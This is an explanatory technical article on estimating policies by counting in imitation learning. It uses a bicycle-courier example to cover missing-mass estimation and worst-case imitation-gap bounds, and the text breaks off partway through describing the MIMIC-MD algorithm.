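# Estimating policies from sparse behavioural data, and why memorised actions generalise poorly to unseen states

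## Policies estimated by counting: definitions and a small example

Imitation learning means recovering a decision rule from a record of someone else's decisions, such as a driver's steering or a doctor's prescriptions. Whoever made those decisions is the demonstrator. Many papers write "expert" instead, which can mislead. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), for example, the expert may follow any rule, good or bad.

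The learner tries to recover a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Roboticists estimate policies from demonstrations because, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), people can sometimes demonstrate a task more easily or safely than they can program it or write a numerical objective for it. Economists estimate the same probabilities and call them conditional choice probabilities.

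The simplest estimate is a table of how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation, with these frequencies used as probabilities. This works well when data are plentiful. In most records, though, the possible situations far outnumber the observations, so most rows are based on a few decisions or none.

### States, actions and runs

Suppose a courier cycles across a town. At every junction the courier can turn left, turn right, go straight on or stop. The junction is the state, meaning the situation in which the courier decides, as recorded in the data. The four options are the actions. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of junctions and actions in one delivery run, and the horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it.

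The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule, a reward function and a horizon. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so where a left turn leads doesn't depend on how the courier reached the junction. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, such as minus the minutes the action takes. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average total reward it earns per run. In Foster and colleagues' version of the imitation problem, the learner sees the demonstrator's states and actions but never the rewards.

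Whoever describes the data decides what counts as a state. The courier's state could be the junction, the junction plus the hour, or the junction plus the number of decisions so far. Theorists often choose the last of these. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) both use a separate table for every step of the run. Separate tables give the learner many more policies to choose from. With three junctions and a horizon of 20, one shared table has 3 rows and separate tables have 60 in total. If we count only policies that always take the same action in the same row, there are 64 for the shared table and about 10^36 for the separate ones. The courier example below uses one table for all steps.

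### The count estimator

Write N(s) for the number of times the record contains state s, and N(s,a) for the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. The count estimator, or empirical policy, is

π̂(a | s) = N(s,a) / N(s), whenever N(s) is above zero.

Here is the courier's record for three junctions.

| Junction | Visits | Left | Right | Straight | Stop | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
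| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | left 0.6, right 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | left 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

Dividing counts gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. The derivation is short and shows what goes wrong at junction C.

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product. It contains one factor π(a | s) for every decision the courier made, and further factors for what the town did: where the run began and where each turn led. *Learning from Scarce Experience* (2002) splits the probability of a history in just this way and points out that the environment's part does not depend on the policy. When comparing policies on a fixed record, then, the learner can ignore it. The learner therefore needs no map of the town to estimate the policy. Taking logarithms and collecting identical terms leaves

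log-likelihood = constant + Σ over s and a of N(s,a) · log π(a | s).

Suppose each state has its own free parameters, so changing the policy at one junction doesn't affect any other. The sum then splits into a separate problem for each junction, which is to choose probabilities p(a) that add up to 1 and maximise Σ N(s,a) log p(a). An action with a count of zero adds nothing to this sum, so its best probability is 0. For the other actions, a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint gives N(s,a)/p(a) = λ, so p(a) = N(s,a)/λ. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, λ = N(s), and the solution is the count estimator p(a) = N(s,a)/N(s). It is a maximum because the logarithm is concave.

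For the courier the whole expression is

60 log π(left | A) + 40 log π(right | A) + 3 log π(left | B) + constant.

Junction C does not appear in the record. Leaving out the constant, the highest achievable log-likelihood is about −67.3 (natural logarithm), and a policy can reach it whether it always stops at C, always turns left there or rolls a die. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no way to choose among these policies. Rajaraman and colleagues show this more generally for a deterministic demonstrator, one who always does the same thing in the same state. Every policy that copies the demonstrator in the recorded states has the same likelihood, because a trajectory's probability does not depend on what the policy does in states the trajectory never visits.

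Most authors break the tie by convention. Rajaraman and colleagues use the observed action frequencies in states that appear in the data and the uniform distribution everywhere else, which gives each of the courier's actions at C probability 0.25. Wagenmaker and colleagues define their baseline identically. The uniform distribution is a reasonable choice, but no observation supports it over "always stop".

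A Bayesian reading changes little here. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe the count estimator with its filler as the most probable policy under a uniform prior, which treats all policies as equally plausible before any data arrive. At C the posterior is still flat, so every policy there ties for most probable. The uniform distribution is the average of all these policies, but averaging at A and B as well would give a different estimator, add-one smoothing.

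The three left turns at junction B give an estimate of exactly 1, but they are also consistent with much lower probabilities. A courier who turns left half the time would produce three lefts in a row one time in eight, and one who turns left 80 percent of the time would do so about half the time. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), gives a sensible 0.05 at A but zero at B, which is absurd because the learner has far less data there.

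### Fitting policies by other means

The log loss of a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. Its sum over the record is the negative log-likelihood (apart from the constant), so minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood. Other losses give different answers from the same counts. A learner that minimises mismatches would always turn left at A, which is the better guess for any single decision and gives an average of 40 mismatches per hundred. The 60/40 mixture averages 48 mismatches, but it reproduces how the courier behaves.

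Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded state-action pairs, so that the policy predicts actions from states. Gammelli and colleagues describe the steps as collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, choosing a loss and minimising it. Theorists call the set of available policies the policy class, Π. The count table is behaviour cloning with log loss and the most permissive class, in which the policy at each state can be set independently of the others. If the learner instead chooses a class that links junctions, for example through a formula in the distance to the depot, the same fitting procedure will use data from A and B to determine the policy at C, but only because of the assumed link.

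Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the behaviour, then derives a policy that earns a lot of that reward. If the courier's turns at A and B suggest a wish to reach the depot quickly, the learner can use that goal to predict the turn at C, provided the learner has a map of the streets.

### Keying the table by history

A table with one row per junction doesn't record what the courier did before arriving, so it can't capture a habit such as never turning left three times in a row. To capture such habits, the learner can key the table by the preceding sequence of states and actions. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) uses this longer key in the same formula as before, dividing the number of times each action followed a given stretch of history by the number of times that stretch occurred.

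The drawback is that the number of rows can grow exponentially with the length of the history. In the usual notation, |A| is the number of actions (unrelated to junction A), and there are up to |A|^t different action histories after t decisions. For the courier that is 1,024 after five decisions, about a million after ten and about a trillion after twenty. A thousand recorded runs can fill at most a thousand rows at any given depth, which after ten decisions is less than 0.1 percent of them. These are upper limits, and a courier with fixed habits will use only a few of the rows. But even short histories leave few visits per row. Splitting the 100 visits to A by the previous two actions gives 16 rows with about six visits each, and splitting by the previous three gives 64 rows with fewer than two.

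Longer keys also fit the record better whether or not history matters. For example, a record might contain two runs that each pass the same junction twice, with the courier going left then right on one run and right then left on the other. A table keyed by junction gives left a probability of 1/2, so the four recorded actions together have probability 1/16. In a table also keyed by the previous action, right always follows left and left always follows right, so the probability rises to 1/4. Yet the courier may have chosen at random each time, with equal probability. Hanna and colleagues note that, in general, a finite record can be more likely under a policy with memory even when the true policy has none.

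The longest possible key is the entire history, and a policy estimated with it replays the data. In the deterministic environment that Hanna and colleagues use as an illustration, this policy generates each recorded trajectory exactly as often as it occurred, and no others. If a history departs from the recorded ones at even one step, its row in the table is empty.

This overfitting helps with one task, off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well another policy would have done using only the demonstrator's records. The common method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded run by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the demonstrator's. Hanna and colleagues found that using observed frequencies in the denominator often gave a smaller error than using the true probabilities, because the frequencies correct for chance variation in the recorded actions.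 Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, later proved that, for the basic version of the method, conditioning the estimated probabilities on longer histories reduces variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones. Empty rows don't cause division by zero here, because the calculation only looks up actions that the demonstrator took.

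Language models are the most familiar case of a history key. Foster and colleagues observe that log-loss behaviour cloning also underlies autoregressive language modelling, in which a model predicts each token (roughly, a word) from the text before it. The state is all the text so far, and almost any long passage is absent from the training data. A count table would therefore be useless, so the models share parameters across positions and contexts.

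### Acting and predicting

People use an estimated policy to act or to predict. In the first case, the learner takes over from the demonstrator, a bicycle courier, and rides the bicycle. The usual measure of success is the imitation gap, J(demonstrator) − J(learner), which is the expected reward lost when the learner replaces the courier. In the second case, the courier keeps riding and the learner gives probabilities for the next turn. The natural measure is then log loss on decisions not used for fitting.

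A flaw in the table can matter for one measure but not the other. At B, the table gives probability zero to everything but left. If left is a good way to go, a learner that copies it forever loses nothing, but the log loss becomes infinite the first time the courier turns right. The empty row at C can instead hurt only the learner. If the courier never goes near C, a predictor will never need that row, but a learner that is doing the riding may take one wrong turn, arrive at C and have to act there.

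Counting can also cause problems when the copied policy is only a starting point for trial-and-error training. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct small decision problems in which, with too few demonstrations, the count estimator at least half the time assigns zero probability to an action the learner needs in order to match the demonstrator. Further training does not correct this, because the learner never tries the missing action.

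A policy can predict demonstrated actions well and still fail when it controls a robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained several kinds of neural-network policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a small arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. He scored them on 25 other demonstrations and then ran them on the arm. The policy with the lowest prediction error on those 25 demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 percent of its attempts, the arm never left its rest pose. Scoring on the test demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the arm eventually moves in every demonstration. When he cut the idle seconds from the start of the training demonstrations, the success of matched versions of the policy rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

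That comparison is not entirely clean, since Cowling scored different kinds of policy over different numbers of future steps. One pair was scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, the two had nearly equal prediction errors (4.98 and 5.11) but succeeded in 38 and 73 percent of attempts, respectively. Almost all of the difference in success came from whether the arm started. Within each kind of policy, prediction error did fall as success rose, but the relationship was no closer than the number of demonstrations alone would explain.

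This result comes from one arm and one task, but a larger study had a similar result. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 281 policies through about 1,700 trials in which a five-fingered hand had to grasp and plug in a network cable. Loss on held-out demonstrations showed no consistent relationship with success. Of 67 measures computed without running the robot, five reliably tracked successful insertion, and only within a single family of policies. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. None of the 67 tracked whether the hand picked up the connector. The team tentatively suggests that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed observations do not reproduce.

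## How much behaviour falls in states the data never showed

A count table gives no guidance at a state missing from the record. How much this matters depends on the probability that the demonstrator's next state is one the record doesn't contain, which statisticians call the missing mass.

### The expected missing mass

Let p(s) be the probability that a visit falls in state s, and suppose for now that the record consists of N independent visits. Each visit misses s with probability 1 − p(s), so all N miss it with probability (1 − p(s))^N. The next visit lands on s with probability p(s). Multiplying the two and adding up over all states gives

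expected missing mass = Σ over s of p(s) · (1 − p(s))^N.

Common states add almost nothing to this sum, because the record is nearly certain to include them. A very rare state adds little because the demonstrator almost never goes there. The derivative of p(1 − p)^N is zero at p = 1/(N+1), so the costliest states are those that the demonstrator visits about once in N decisions. Each of these adds slightly less than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. No state can add more, so with |S| states

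expected missing mass ≤ |S| / (eN).

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) derives this bound, and a sharper one, e^(−N/|S|), for records with no more visits than there are states. For such records, the worst case is a demonstrator who visits all states equally often.

Two examples show how much the distribution of visits matters. In one, the demonstrator visits 10,000 states equally often. In the other, ten common states each receive 9 percent of visits, and 10,000 rare states share the remaining 10 percent.

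| Visits | Missing mass, equal states | Missing mass, common and rare states | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 500,000 | almost 0 | 0.07% | 0.7% |

With 5,000 visits, the example with equal states has far more missing mass. Ten times as much data nearly eliminates it, but only lowers the missing mass in the other example from 9.5 to 6.1 percent, because most of the extra visits go to the ten common states. Only about 500 of the first 5,000 visits reach rare states, and they cover about 488 of the 10,000. When the demonstrator next enters a rare state, there is a 95 percent chance that its row is empty.

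Some distributions come very close to the upper bound. Berend and Kontorovich show that once visits clearly outnumber states, the distribution with the most missing mass has one heavy state and many equally light ones. For 10,000 states and 50,000 visits, the heavy state takes about 80 percent of visits, and the missing mass is almost exactly the 7.4 percent in the table.

If the list of states is infinite, no bound that depends only on N falls to zero as N grows. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an expected missing mass above it at every N. This matters for tables keyed by a history of unlimited length, which have no limit on the number of possible rows.

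All these figures are averages over possible records, but a single record is unlikely to be much worse. According to *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012), the probability that the missing mass after N visits exceeds its expectation by more than ε is at most e^(−Nε²), whatever the distribution. With 5,000 visits, the chance of exceeding it by more than three percentage points is at most 1.1 percent.

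### From single steps to whole trajectories

The chance of reaching an unrecorded state grows with the number of decisions. If the missing mass is 9.5 percent and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of 50 decisions stays within recorded states is 0.905^50, or about 0.7 percent. With a missing mass of 6.1 percent, it is about 4 percent. For half of all 50-step runs to stay within recorded states, the missing mass has to fall below 1.4 percent, which takes about 200,000 visits in the example with common and rare states.

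Real steps are not independent, and this can greatly change the share of runs that stay inside the record. The average number of unseen states in a run is 50 × 0.095, or about 4.8, however the steps depend on each other, but those states may cluster in certain runs. If some deliveries go entirely through unrecorded streets and the others avoid them, as many as 90.5 percent of runs could stay inside the record. If every delivery ends in an unfamiliar street, none would. The 0.7 percent figure therefore illustrates how quickly small gaps add up, and a real estimate would need data on whole runs.

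These calculations also assume that the demonstrator chooses the actions. If the learner chooses them instead, it may reach states missing from the data more often, and how much reward it loses as a result depends on the environment.

The number of visits can also be much smaller than the total number of decisions. A hundred runs of 50 steps contain 5,000 decisions, but if the learner keeps a separate table for each step, as Rajaraman and colleagues do in their theory of imitation learning, each table gets only 100 of them. With 10,000 equally likely states at every step, 99 percent of the mass is missing. Because separate runs are independent, the formula applies exactly at each step, with N now the number of runs. Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average missing mass per step by 4|S|/(9N), about a fifth looser than |S|/(eN).

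### Estimating the missing mass from the record

The formula requires the probabilities p(s), which the learner doesn't have. The Good–Turing estimate requires neither these probabilities nor the total number of states. It is the number of states that occur exactly once in the record, divided by N. In the example with common and rare states, a typical record of 5,000 visits has about 476 such states, which gives the correct answer of 9.5 percent.

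The share of visits whose state occurs only once estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that a new visit would reach an unseen state. If visits are independent, any recorded visit can stand in for a new one, and we can check whether its state appears among the other N − 1. The fraction of visits that fail this check is exactly the share whose state occurs once. The expected number of states that occur once is Σ N · p(s) · (1 − p(s))^(N−1), and dividing by N gives the expected missing mass of a record of N − 1 visits. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/N.

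Its random error is also small. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, proved that for large N the estimator's worst-case mean squared error lies between 0.608/N and 0.618/N, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/N. With 5,000 independent visits, the typical error is about 1.1 percentage points in the worst case, and no method could guarantee less than 0.7.

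An error of one percentage point matters little when 61 percent of the mass is missing, but a lot when the true figure is small and runs are long. If steps are independent, 95 percent of 50-step runs visit only recorded states at a missing mass of 0.1 percent, but only about 60 percent do at 1 percent. No method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value without assumptions about how quickly the probabilities of rare states fall. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, proved that for every estimator and every sample size, there are distributions for which the estimate is almost certainly off by a large proportion of the true value.

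Favaro and Naulet give confidence intervals that need no such assumptions, but the intervals are wide. For a typical 5,000-visit record from the example with common and rare states, their formula gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 17.5 percent, compared with an estimate of 9.5 percent.

### When successive states depend on each other

A courier's next junction is usually close to the last one, and a log that records positions every few seconds may list the same junction many times while the courier waits at a light. If the learner removes one of these entries, near-copies remain, so the state looks familiar even if the courier has been there only once. In the extreme case where every visit to a junction fills at least two consecutive entries, no state occurs exactly once in the log, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero however little of the town the log covers.

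Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse this failure with a "sticky" process. At each step, the process jumps with probability p to a state drawn at random from a very long list, and otherwise stays put. If p is one half and the list is far longer than the record, nearly all of the mass is missing. A state occurs exactly once only if the process jumps in and immediately jumps out, which happens about a quarter of the time. Good–Turing therefore estimates the missing mass at about 25 percent, when it is actually close to 100 percent. A longer record doesn't help if the list is still far longer.

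Their remedy, the Windowed Good–Turing estimator or WingIt, removes a visit's neighbours along with the visit itself:

1. Choose a window length τ.
2. For each visit, set aside every entry fewer than τ steps before or after it.
3. Check whether the visit's state appears anywhere in the rest of the record.
4. The estimate is the share of visits whose state does not.

With τ = 1 this is ordinary Good–Turing. The calculation is fast because it uses only the positions of each state's first and last occurrences.

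The right window length depends on the mixing time, T, which is the number of steps after which the starting point has largely stopped mattering. Formally, T is the time until the distribution of the current state, from any start, is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run distribution. (The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.) Pananjady and colleagues proved that, with a window of about T · log(N/T), the mean squared error is at most a constant times (T/N) · log(N/T). The number of states does not appear in this guarantee. No estimator can do better than order T/N across all processes with that mixing time, so WingIt is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Because successive states are dependent, a record of 5,000 steps with T = 50 gives only about as much information as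 100 independent visits.

In simulations of the sticky process with p = 0.5 and 1.2 states per observation, the error of ordinary Good–Turing did not fall as the record grew. The error also did not fall with a window of 4. It did fall with a window of 8, and longer windows increased it only slightly. A learner rarely knows the mixing time, so the team also tried choosing the window from the data. Their procedure compares estimates from the first third of the record with the share of entries in the last third that do not appear in the first third. It worked well except on very sticky processes with short records.

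Dependence is not always this harmful. The same team took stretches of *A Tale of Two Cities*, treating each word as a state and the whole novel's word frequencies as the true probabilities. The missing mass fell from about 45 percent after 600 words to about 10 percent after 19,200. Every window length they tried, including 1, gave similar errors, probably because English seldom repeats a word immediately. Missing mass may be harder to estimate for word sequences. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a 1996 test on a million words in which Good–Turing did not fit the observed probability of unseen two-word and three-word sequences. The proposed explanation was that successive sequences are not independent.

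WingIt estimates the chance that a visit unconnected to the record would reach an unseen state. Predicting the courier's next junction requires a different probability. In the sticky example with p one half, that junction is new only about 50 percent of the time, because otherwise the courier stays put. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, estimate this probability by removing each visit and the τ − 1 entries after it, while keeping everything before it. This matches the prediction problem, where the next state has a recorded past but no recorded future. They prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to T/N, without the logarithm, and that no method can improve on that rate.

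Such guarantees describe how error shrinks in long records and give little assurance for short ones. For a Markov chain with a mixing time of 4 and 5,000 observations, the upper bound that Nakul and colleagues prove still allows a typical error of more than 36 percentage points, although their estimator did far better in simulation. Both theorems also assume one long trajectory whose statistics don't change over time, which poorly describes short delivery runs that all start at the depot. When the record contains many separate runs, a simpler method is to remove one whole run at a time and count how many of its states occur in no other run. This works even when observations within a run are dependent, provided the runs are independent of each other.

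### Noise in the rows that have data

The estimated policy can be poor even in a state that appears in the data, if that state was visited only a few times. If an action has probability p = 0.6 in a state, the standard error of its estimated probability after n visits is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 5 percentage points for 100 visits and 28 for 3. Halving the error takes four times as many visits.

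At junction B, a courier who turns left 60 percent of the time would turn left on all three recorded visits with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If a town had 1,000 junctions, each with three recorded visits and a true left-turn rate of 60 percent, the table would give a left turn a probability of 100 percent at about 216 of them.

Rows with this little data are normal when states outnumber visits. In the example with 10,000 equally likely states and 5,000 visits, 61 percent of the rows are empty, 30 percent have one visit and 8 percent have two. Only 1.4 percent have at least as much data as junction B. A row with one visit gives probability 1 to the action taken on that visit, however often the demonstrator would choose it.

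If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, p is 0 or 1 and the standard error is zero, so one visit fills the row correctly. Errors then remain only in unseen states, whose expected mass shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A demonstrator who varies is harder to estimate, especially when there are many actions. Each action's frequency is off by at most √(p(a)/n) on average. Adding these errors over all actions and halving the total shows that the expected total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is at most ½√(|A|/n), where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is 0.10 with four actions and 100 visits to a state, but with 400 actions it takes 10,000 visits to get the same bound.

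Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this √(|A|/n) rate is unavoidable even with only one state, and is much slower than the 1/N rate for a consistent demonstrator. It applies to copying the whole distribution of actions, as a predictor must. A learner that only has to match the demonstrator's reward may need less data.

### Zero counts and infinite log loss

Junction B has already shown that a zero count can make the log loss infinite. One such decision is enough to make the average over a whole test set infinite too. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, explains why this makes observed frequencies inadequate as a general method. The expected extra log loss from using estimates p̂ in place of the true probabilities p is the relative entropy,

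Σ over a of p(a) · log(p(a) / p̂(a)),

and a single action with a positive p(a) and a zero count makes the whole sum infinite.

If every action has positive probability, the count table's extra loss averaged over possible records is infinite at any finite n, because there is some chance that an action has not yet occurred. The typical extra loss is still small when n is large. Standard large-sample theory puts it at about (|A| − 1)/(2n), which is only 0.015 for four actions and 100 visits.

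This chance is often large even in rows that seem to have plenty of data. The courier's record has 100 visits to junction A and no stops. A courier who stops there 1 percent of the time would produce such a record with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The table would then have a 50 percent chance of an infinite loss within the next 69 visits. It takes about 300 visits to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an action at least once.

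The missing-mass formula covers this case too, with actions in place of states and the visits to one junction in place of the whole record. With four actions and 100 independent visits, the expected probability that the next action has not been seen there before is at most 4/(100e), or 1.5 percent. With three visits it can be as high as 42 percent. The Good–Turing estimate is little help with as few visits as junction B has. It gives zero there because no action occurred exactly once.

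Log loss also reverses the ranking of the two junctions with the least data on the courier. With the uniform filler, the loss at C is log 4, or about 1.39, whatever the courier does, while the loss at B has no upper limit. Giving each unseen action at B even a little probability makes the loss there finite.

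## Worst-case theorems for policies stored as tables

The reward a learner can lose because of empty rows depends on how often it reaches them and on what happens next. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the worst case in 2020. In their setting, a learner receives N recorded runs of H decisions each, from an environment with |S| states, and keeps a separate table for every step. Each decision yields a reward between 0 and 1, so the total for a run is at most H. The learner sees no rewards and doesn't know where actions lead.

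Under these conditions, a learner that copies the demonstrator has an expected imitation gap of at most order |S|H²/N, and for every method there is some problem on which the gap is that large. ("Order" means that constant factors are left out.)

### From missing mass to lost reward

If the demonstrator is deterministic, a learner that copies the record can err only in unseen states. The bound of 4|S|/(9N) on the average missing mass per step then also applies to the learner's error rate, ε, in the states the demonstrator reaches.

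Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner with error rate ε falls short of the expert's total reward over H steps by at most εH². One factor of H appears because the learner can make a mistake at any of H steps, and the other because it can lose all the reward in the rest of the run after a mistake. Suppose each step is worth one point and the learner never recovers. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and forfeits the remaining H − t + 1 points. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 1.3 points over 50 steps and 4.9 points over 100, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

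This informal argument has a gap, because the error rate describes states the demonstrator reaches, and the learner may reach others. Rajaraman and colleagues close the gap by replacing the demonstrator with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the demonstrator makes the first τ decisions in a run and the learner makes the rest. If the learner takes over one step earlier, only the decision-maker at step τ changes. The demonstrator has made every earlier decision, so the state at step τ is one the demonstrator would reach, and the learner errs there at the measured rate. Each error loses at most H points. After H such replacements the learner makes every decision, and the total loss is at most H × Hε.

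Combining the two steps gives a gap of at most 4|S|H²/(9N). For 1,000 states and 50 steps, this bound is 2,500,000/N if we leave out the constant 4/9. No learner can lose more than 50 points, so the bound is informative only when N exceeds 50,000 runs, or 2.5 million decisions. The learner's 50 tables also have 50,000 rows in total, so there must be more runs than rows. Including the constant lowers the threshold to about 22,000 runs. This guarantee applies to the average over possible records. A guarantee that covers 95 percent of records requires about 55,000 runs, given the constants in the proof.

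The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N because the record includes the demonstrator's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers a learner that is given only features of the situations the demonstrator reached. In the worst case, this learner needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to bring the gap down to ε, even if the demonstrator is deterministic. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

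### Why no learner can beat this rate

To prove the matching lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner cannot recover from any mistake. One state is a trap that gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, the demonstrator's action earns one point and leads to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Any other action earns nothing and leads to the trap.

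The fixed distribution gives |S| − 2 states a probability of 1/(N+1) each and puts the rest on one common state. A probability of 1/(N+1) maximises a state's expected contribution to the missing mass, so at every step outside the trap the chance of meeting an unrecorded state averages at least (|S| − 2)/(e(N+1)). The proof also draws the demonstrator's action at random, separately for each state and step, so no method can guess the right action in an unrecorded state with probability above 1/|A|.

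With 1,000 states, 50 steps, four actions and 50,000 runs, even the best learner loses about 6.4 of the 50 points on average in this problem. The upper bound for the same numbers, including its constant factor, is 22 points, so the true worst case lies between about 6.4 and 22.

Ross and Bagnell had already given an example with quadratic loss, but it assumed an error rate for the learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning has no gap on that example after a single recorded run, and they give a construction that applies to every learner.

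It also applies to learners that can ask the demonstrator for advice while acting, as in the DAgger algorithm. Advice is useless in the trap, so a learner gets the most information by following the demonstrator at every step, which gives it the same data as a recording. However, this comparison counts whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts the individual states for which the demonstrator supplies an action, and proves that asking can then beat behaviour cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from.

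Modelling something other than the policy does not always avoid the dependence on |S|. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that model the demonstrator's value function, the expected remaining reward after each action in each state. If the only assumption is that the learner's set of candidate functions includes the true one, any method that uses only recordings needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the policy class. If the learner can question the demonstrator, the paper's algorithm needs an amount of data that depends on the number of candidate value functions instead.

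### Demonstrators who vary their actions

When the demonstrator doesn't always take the same action in a given state, the direct approach is to bound the total variation distance between the table and the demonstrator's true action probabilities, then multiply by H². The resulting bound is weak because that distance shrinks only in proportion to √(|A|/N).

Rajaraman and colleagues found that the expected gap is much smaller. They analyse the count estimator with the uniform distribution in empty rows, which they call MIMIC-EMP, and prove that its expected gap is at most

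|S| · H² · ln(N) / N.

The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. The proof uses a coupling, which generates two random processes from the same random draws so that they can be compared directly.

Suppose someone prepares a separate long list of actions for each state at each step, drawing every entry from the demonstrator's true probabilities for that state and step. Whenever a recorded run reaches that state at that step, the demonstrator takes the next unused action on the corresponding list. The resulting record has exactly the same distribution as one in which the demonstrator draws each action at random upon reaching the state.

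Now consider two policies that use these lists:

- The *first-action policy* always takes the first recorded action in a state, and chooses uniformly if the state is unrecorded.
- The *oracle policy* takes the first action on the list in every state, recorded or not. No real learner could follow it, because the lists for unrecorded states are hidden.

Averaged over possible records, the first-action policy earns the same reward as MIMIC-EMP. When MIMIC-EMP samples from the observed frequencies, it effectively picks one of the recorded actions at random, and the first recorded action has the same distribution as any other. The oracle policy earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, because the first entry on each list is drawn from the demonstrator's probabilities.

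The two policies differ only in unrecorded states, so noise in the recorded rows does not affect the comparison. The expected gap is therefore at most H times the probability that the oracle policy reaches an unrecorded state during a run.

The remaining step is to bound that probability. If the demonstrator reaches a given state at a given step with probability p, the oracle does so with the same average probability, and the record misses the state with probability (1 − p)^N. These two events are not independent, because the record and the oracle use the same lists, so the proof uses the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their product. The smaller one is at most ln(N)/N. Summing over |S| states and H steps gives |S|H ln(N)/N, and multiplying by H gives the result. For 1,000 states and 50 steps, this bound falls below 50 points only after about 670,000 runs, compared with 22,000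 for a deterministic demonstrator.

The argument relies on a separate table for each step, so a run uses each row at most once. With one shared table, a courier could pass the same junction twice in a run, and errors in that row might not average out.

### Why noise still matters for prediction

"On average" here means averaged over the possible records. Suppose a courier turns left 60 percent of the time, and a left turn earns one point while a right turn earns nothing. After one recorded visit, the table gives the recorded turn a probability of 1. That turn is left in 60 percent of possible records, so a learner using the table earns 0.6 points on average, exactly as the courier does.

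The table predicts poorly whichever turn it has recorded. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.4 if it has recorded a left turn and 0.6 if it has recorded a right turn, or 0.48 on average. Its log loss becomes infinite as soon as the courier makes the other turn. The effects of overestimates and underestimates on reward can cancel across records, but both add to prediction error, so the coupling argument gives no guarantee for a predictor.

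The guarantee is also limited for a learner that has only one record. With 100 recorded visits, the learner's expected reward in this example is typically about 0.05 points above or below the courier's. These errors average to zero across records, but that does not remove the error from any one learner's record. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the relevant lower bound, proved by Foster and colleagues. When the demonstrator's actions vary, reaching a gap of ε can require on the order of 1/ε² runs.

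The coupling argument compares the learner with the demonstrator as recorded, including any mistakes. Someone who records a tired courier may instead want the learner to match the route the courier intended. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the learner sees noisy actions but has to match the noise-free demonstrator, the number of runs it needs can grow in proportion to H/ε², even if it can query the noisy demonstrator.

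### Learning with a map

The lower bound of |S|H²/N assumes that the learner doesn't know where actions lead. A courier with a map can do better because, after a wrong turn into an unrecorded street, they can see which way leads back to the usual route.

Maximum likelihood can't use this information. Policies that copy a deterministic demonstrator in the recorded states still have equal likelihood, because the map affects only the part of the likelihood that all policies share. One of these policies may return to the route while another rides further away. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the worst of these policies can still have a gap of order |S|H²/N, so maximum likelihood is not optimal here.

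Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, chooses among the tied policies by comparing where they lead with where the demonstrator went:

1. Split the recorded runs at random into two halves.
2. Consider only policies that copy the demonstrator in every state recorded in the first half.
3. In the second half, find the runs that enter a state missing from the first half. For each later step, count how often these runs visit each state and take each action there.
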